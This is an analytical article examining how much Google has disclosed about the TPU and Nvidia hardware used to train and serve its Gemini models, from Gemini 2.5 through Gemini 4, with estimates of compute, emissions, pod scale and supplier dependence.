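Google has published much less detail about how it trained Gemini 3 than about how it trained Gemini 2.5 and Gemma. The main source is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a short summary published with the model. It lists TPUs as the hardware and JAX and Pathways as the software, but does not give the TPU generation, the number of chips or the datacenters involved. Most of the hardware paragraph is about the general advantages of TPUs, such as their large memory.

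The Gemini 2.5 report doesn't establish which TPUs trained Gemini 3 Pro, because Gemini 3 Pro is not a modified version of an earlier model and had its own pre-training run. Its knowledge cutoff is January 2025, and Google Cloud didn't make Ironwood generally available until that November, the month Gemini 3 Pro was released. Much of the pre-training therefore probably ran on v5p or Trillium. Google may also have used Ironwood internally before customers could rent it, particularly for post-training.

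### From card to card

For the smaller Flash models, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* names TPUs in the same words as the Gemini 3 Pro card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), a card from May, refers the reader to the 3 Flash card for hardware. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), from July, refers the reader to the 3.5 Flash card.

The last card in the chain dates from December 2025, but Gemini 3.6 Flash has knowledge up to March 2026. Some of that model's training must therefore have taken place after Google published the card that is supposed to describe its hardware. Google presumably used TPUs for the later training too, but the cards don't show which ones.

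Gemini 4 followed in the autumn of 2026. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon dated 13 October 2026. In July, Google had called Gemini 4 its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). That could refer to the size of the model, the amount of data or the number of chips. Ironwood is the most likely chip for the pre-training, since it had been on general sale for eight months by July. But Google has often kept older TPUs in use for large jobs, so the dates alone can't confirm this.

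### What Google told Stanford

Google also withholds a lot about models it has documented better. The *Google Transparency Report*, published in December 2025 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), contains Google's answers to a fixed set of questions about Gemini 2.5 Pro. CRFM gives one point for each adequate answer.

Google earned one point on the nine questions about computing resources, for disclosing that it trained the model on its own systems. It received no point for hardware because it repeated the description in the Gemini 2.5 report, which leaves out the number of chips. It also declined to disclose the amount of computation, how long training took, the energy and water used, the carbon emissions and how it divides computing power among its teams.

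Google withheld the amount of computation mainly for commercial reasons. It argued that competitors could combine this number with others to work out its approach. This is plausible, because anyone who knows two of the three quantities (computation, parameters and training tokens) can estimate the third.

Google's reason for withholding energy and emissions figures is weaker. It answered that precise and consistent measurements were not yet technically feasible, but CRFM asks for only one significant figure and accepts estimates. Google engineers have since published a simple way to estimate emissions. Jouppi and colleagues multiply the number of operations by a chip's emissions per operation. For v5p, the rate is 265 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per 10¹⁸ operations. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations (Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra) on v5p would cause emissions of about 13,000 tonnes.

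Google could do the same calculation for Gemini 2.5, but if it published the emissions, anyone could divide them by 265 grams to work out the amount of computation. The commercial reason may therefore explain both refusals.

### Ironwood

Ironwood succeeds v5p for very large pods. Each chip peaks at 2,307 teraflops at 16-bit precision, five times the speed of v5p, and has 192 gibibytes of memory, twice as much as v5p. A pod has 9,216 chips and a combined peak of 21.3 exaflops.

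That is more than the combined 15.7 exaflops of the 57,000 v4 chips in Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra. At 40% of its peak speed, a single Ironwood pod could do all of Ultra's estimated training in 68 days. Google needed several sites to train Ultra in 2023, but by 2025 it could have trained a model of that size in one building. It still needs several pods if its models have kept growing.

Each Ironwood chip calculates five times as fast as a v5p chip, but its links to other chips are no faster, so communication can take up a larger share of every step. The extra memory helps because each copy of a model needs fewer chips. For example, the weights of a model the size of PaLM would fill 11 chips instead of 21.

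The pod is also large enough to include spare chips. Its chips form 144 cubes, and four jobs of 2,048 chips each use 128 of them, which leaves 16 to replace any that fail. According to Jouppi and colleagues, this is why Google did not choose a power of two, such as 8,192 chips, for the pod's size.

Ironwood can also work with 8-bit numbers. These are less precise than 16-bit numbers, but they need smaller circuits and less memory, so a chip can process more of them per second. At 8-bit precision, the pod's peak doubles to 42.5 exaflops.

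### TPU 8t and the million-chip figure

Google says that a 9,600-chip pod of TPU 8t, its next training chip, reaches a peak of 121 exaflops at 4-bit precision. That is nearly six times Ironwood's 21.3 exaflops, but Ironwood's figure is for 16-bit precision, so much of the difference may come from the shorter numbers. If TPU 8t's speed doubles each time the number of bits halves, as Ironwood's does between 16 and 8 bits, its pod would reach about 30 exaflops at 16-bit precision, or 1.4 times Ironwood's speed.

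Google also says its systems can link more than a million of these chips across sites, and it is targeting goodput of over 97%. A million chips would fill about 104 pods.

Meeting the target at that scale would be hard. If four chips share a host machine, as in v4, v5p and Ironwood, a million chips need 250,000 hosts. At the failure rate that Zu and colleagues measured on v4, a host would fail about every seven minutes. To lose less than 3% of its time, the job could stop for only 13 seconds per failure. Reconfiguring the Gemini 2.5 run took tens of seconds, though Google later reported delays of a few seconds for Gemma 4.

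Both figures describe what Google designed the system to do, not how it trained any Gemini model. In 2026, Jouppi and colleagues still used the Gemini 2.5 run on v5p as their example of training across datacenters, and they named no Gemini model trained on Ironwood or TPU 8t.

Google's *3 things to know about Ironwood, our latest TPU* states more broadly that "our models are trained on the newest TPU generations", which has a similar problem. The Gemini 2.5 run on v5p and the Gemma 4 model trained on v4 are exceptions.

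### How the claim developed

When Google announced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, it said it had trained the model on chips designed in-house. DCD considered this an important step toward breaking Nvidia's hold on the market. A year later, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that TPUs had powered 100% of the training and inference of Gemini 2.0. In November 2025, Google confirmed that Gemini 3 Pro "was fully trained on our custom TPUs" and that it was serving the model only on TPUs at the time.

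Other statements sound similar but are weaker. *Announcing Ironwood TPUs General Availability and new Axion VMs* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2025) says that Gemini and Anthropic's Claude both "train and serve" on TPUs. Anthropic also uses Nvidia GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips for Claude, so the phrase can't mean that a model uses only TPUs. The model cards also name TPUs without ruling out other hardware. Naming JAX doesn't rule it out either, because JAX also runs on GPUs.

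Nvidia responded on 25 November 2025, after its shares fell on reports that Meta might buy TPUs. It congratulated Google on its progress and added that "we continue to supply to Google". It also said that its technology was a generation ahead of the industry and was the only platform that runs every AI model everywhere.

Nvidia did not dispute that Google had trained Gemini 3 on TPUs, although it had an obvious interest in disputing it. Its reply was about the wider market and Google as a customer. The two companies' statements are compatible, because Google can train its main models without Nvidia's chips and still buy many of those chips for other purposes.

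The claim is well supported for training up to Gemini 3 Pro. Almost all the evidence comes from Google, which rents out its chips and so has a commercial reason to promote them. But the evidence includes detailed technical reports as well as marketing, and the systems described in those reports, such as the optical switches and Pathways, would make little sense if Google trained Gemini mostly on GPUs. There is less evidence for later models. Google most likely still trains them on TPUs, since moving a large run to GPUs would mean giving up much of this infrastructure.

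### Running Gemini

The claim holds less fully for running the models than for training them. In April 2025, Google announced that customers would be able to run Gemini in their own datacenters on Nvidia's Blackwell systems, through Google Distributed Cloud. This product is meant for organisations such as governments and banks that can't send sensitive data to a public cloud. Many of them already use Nvidia hardware.

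This doesn't necessarily contradict the November 2025 statement, which concerned one model at one time. Google could have been serving Gemini 3 Pro only on TPUs while customers ran earlier Gemini models on Nvidia systems. But it means the 100% figure for Gemini 2.0 can't be extended to every later Gemini model. Gemini Nano is a smaller exception, because it runs on the chips in users' phones.

The share of Gemini's total use that runs on Nvidia hardware is not public. It is probably small, because Google's own products, including Search and the Gemini app, serve far more people than the private datacenters of a few large organisations.

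Google also reportedly plans a chip called Frozen v2 for running Gemini. If the reports are right, the chip would free more of Google's other TPUs for training. The plan suggests that Google expects to be short of computing power.

### Google as a company

Google as a whole depends on Nvidia because Google Cloud rents Nvidia GPUs to customers alongside TPUs. In early 2025, it introduced the A4 and A4X machines, which use Nvidia's B200 and GB200 chips. Many customers have written their software for Nvidia's chips and would have to adapt it for TPUs, so a cloud provider without GPUs would lose their business.

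Google's largest known commitment of this kind became public in June 2026. It agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, $920 million a month to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from October 2026 to June 2029. That is roughly $8,400 per chip per month, and about $30 billion over the 33 months. If the chips are about as fast as Ironwood chips, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips are, they provide about as much computing power as twelve Ironwood pods.

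The contract doesn't show that Google trains Gemini on Nvidia chips. Google could rent the chips to cloud customers, run Gemini on them or use them for research. They came too late for the pre-training of Gemini 4 Argon, since that was under way by July 2026 and the model had a model card by mid-October. The timing doesn't rule out using them to train later models, which Google's statements of 2024 and 2025 do not cover.

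The contract shows that Google's own chips don't meet all of its needs. One reason is that Google also sells access to TPUs. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of them. The Gemini team can't use the TPUs that Anthropic is using, so selling more TPU access can increase Google's need for other chips.

SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that covers the chip industry, describes this as a contest inside the company, writing that the Gemini team and Google Cloud used to fight desperately over computing power and that Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had won. This is an outsider's account, and Google declined to tell Stanford how it divides computing power among its teams. But heavy sales of TPUs and a $30 billion contract for Nvidia chips are what one would expect if the cloud business were taking a growing share of the computing power.

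### Suppliers

On its Ironwood page, Google contrasts itself with competitors that "rely on external vendors". The contrast holds for chip design. Google DeepMind can ask Google's TPU engineers directly for features that Gemini needs. Jouppi and colleagues add that Google can tune its models for a new TPU before the chip is released, while outside developers must wait for the release.

But Google relies on external vendors for almost everything after that. Broadcom, an American chip company, has helped turn Google's designs into finished chips for most of the TPU's history. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The memory also comes from outside suppliers. Each Ironwood chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a full pod needs almost 74,000. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the world's supply.

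Nvidia uses TSMC and the same three memory makers. Designing its own chips spares Google from paying Nvidia's profit margin and waiting for Nvidia's deliveries, but Google still has to compete with Nvidia for memory and factory capacity when either is in short supply.
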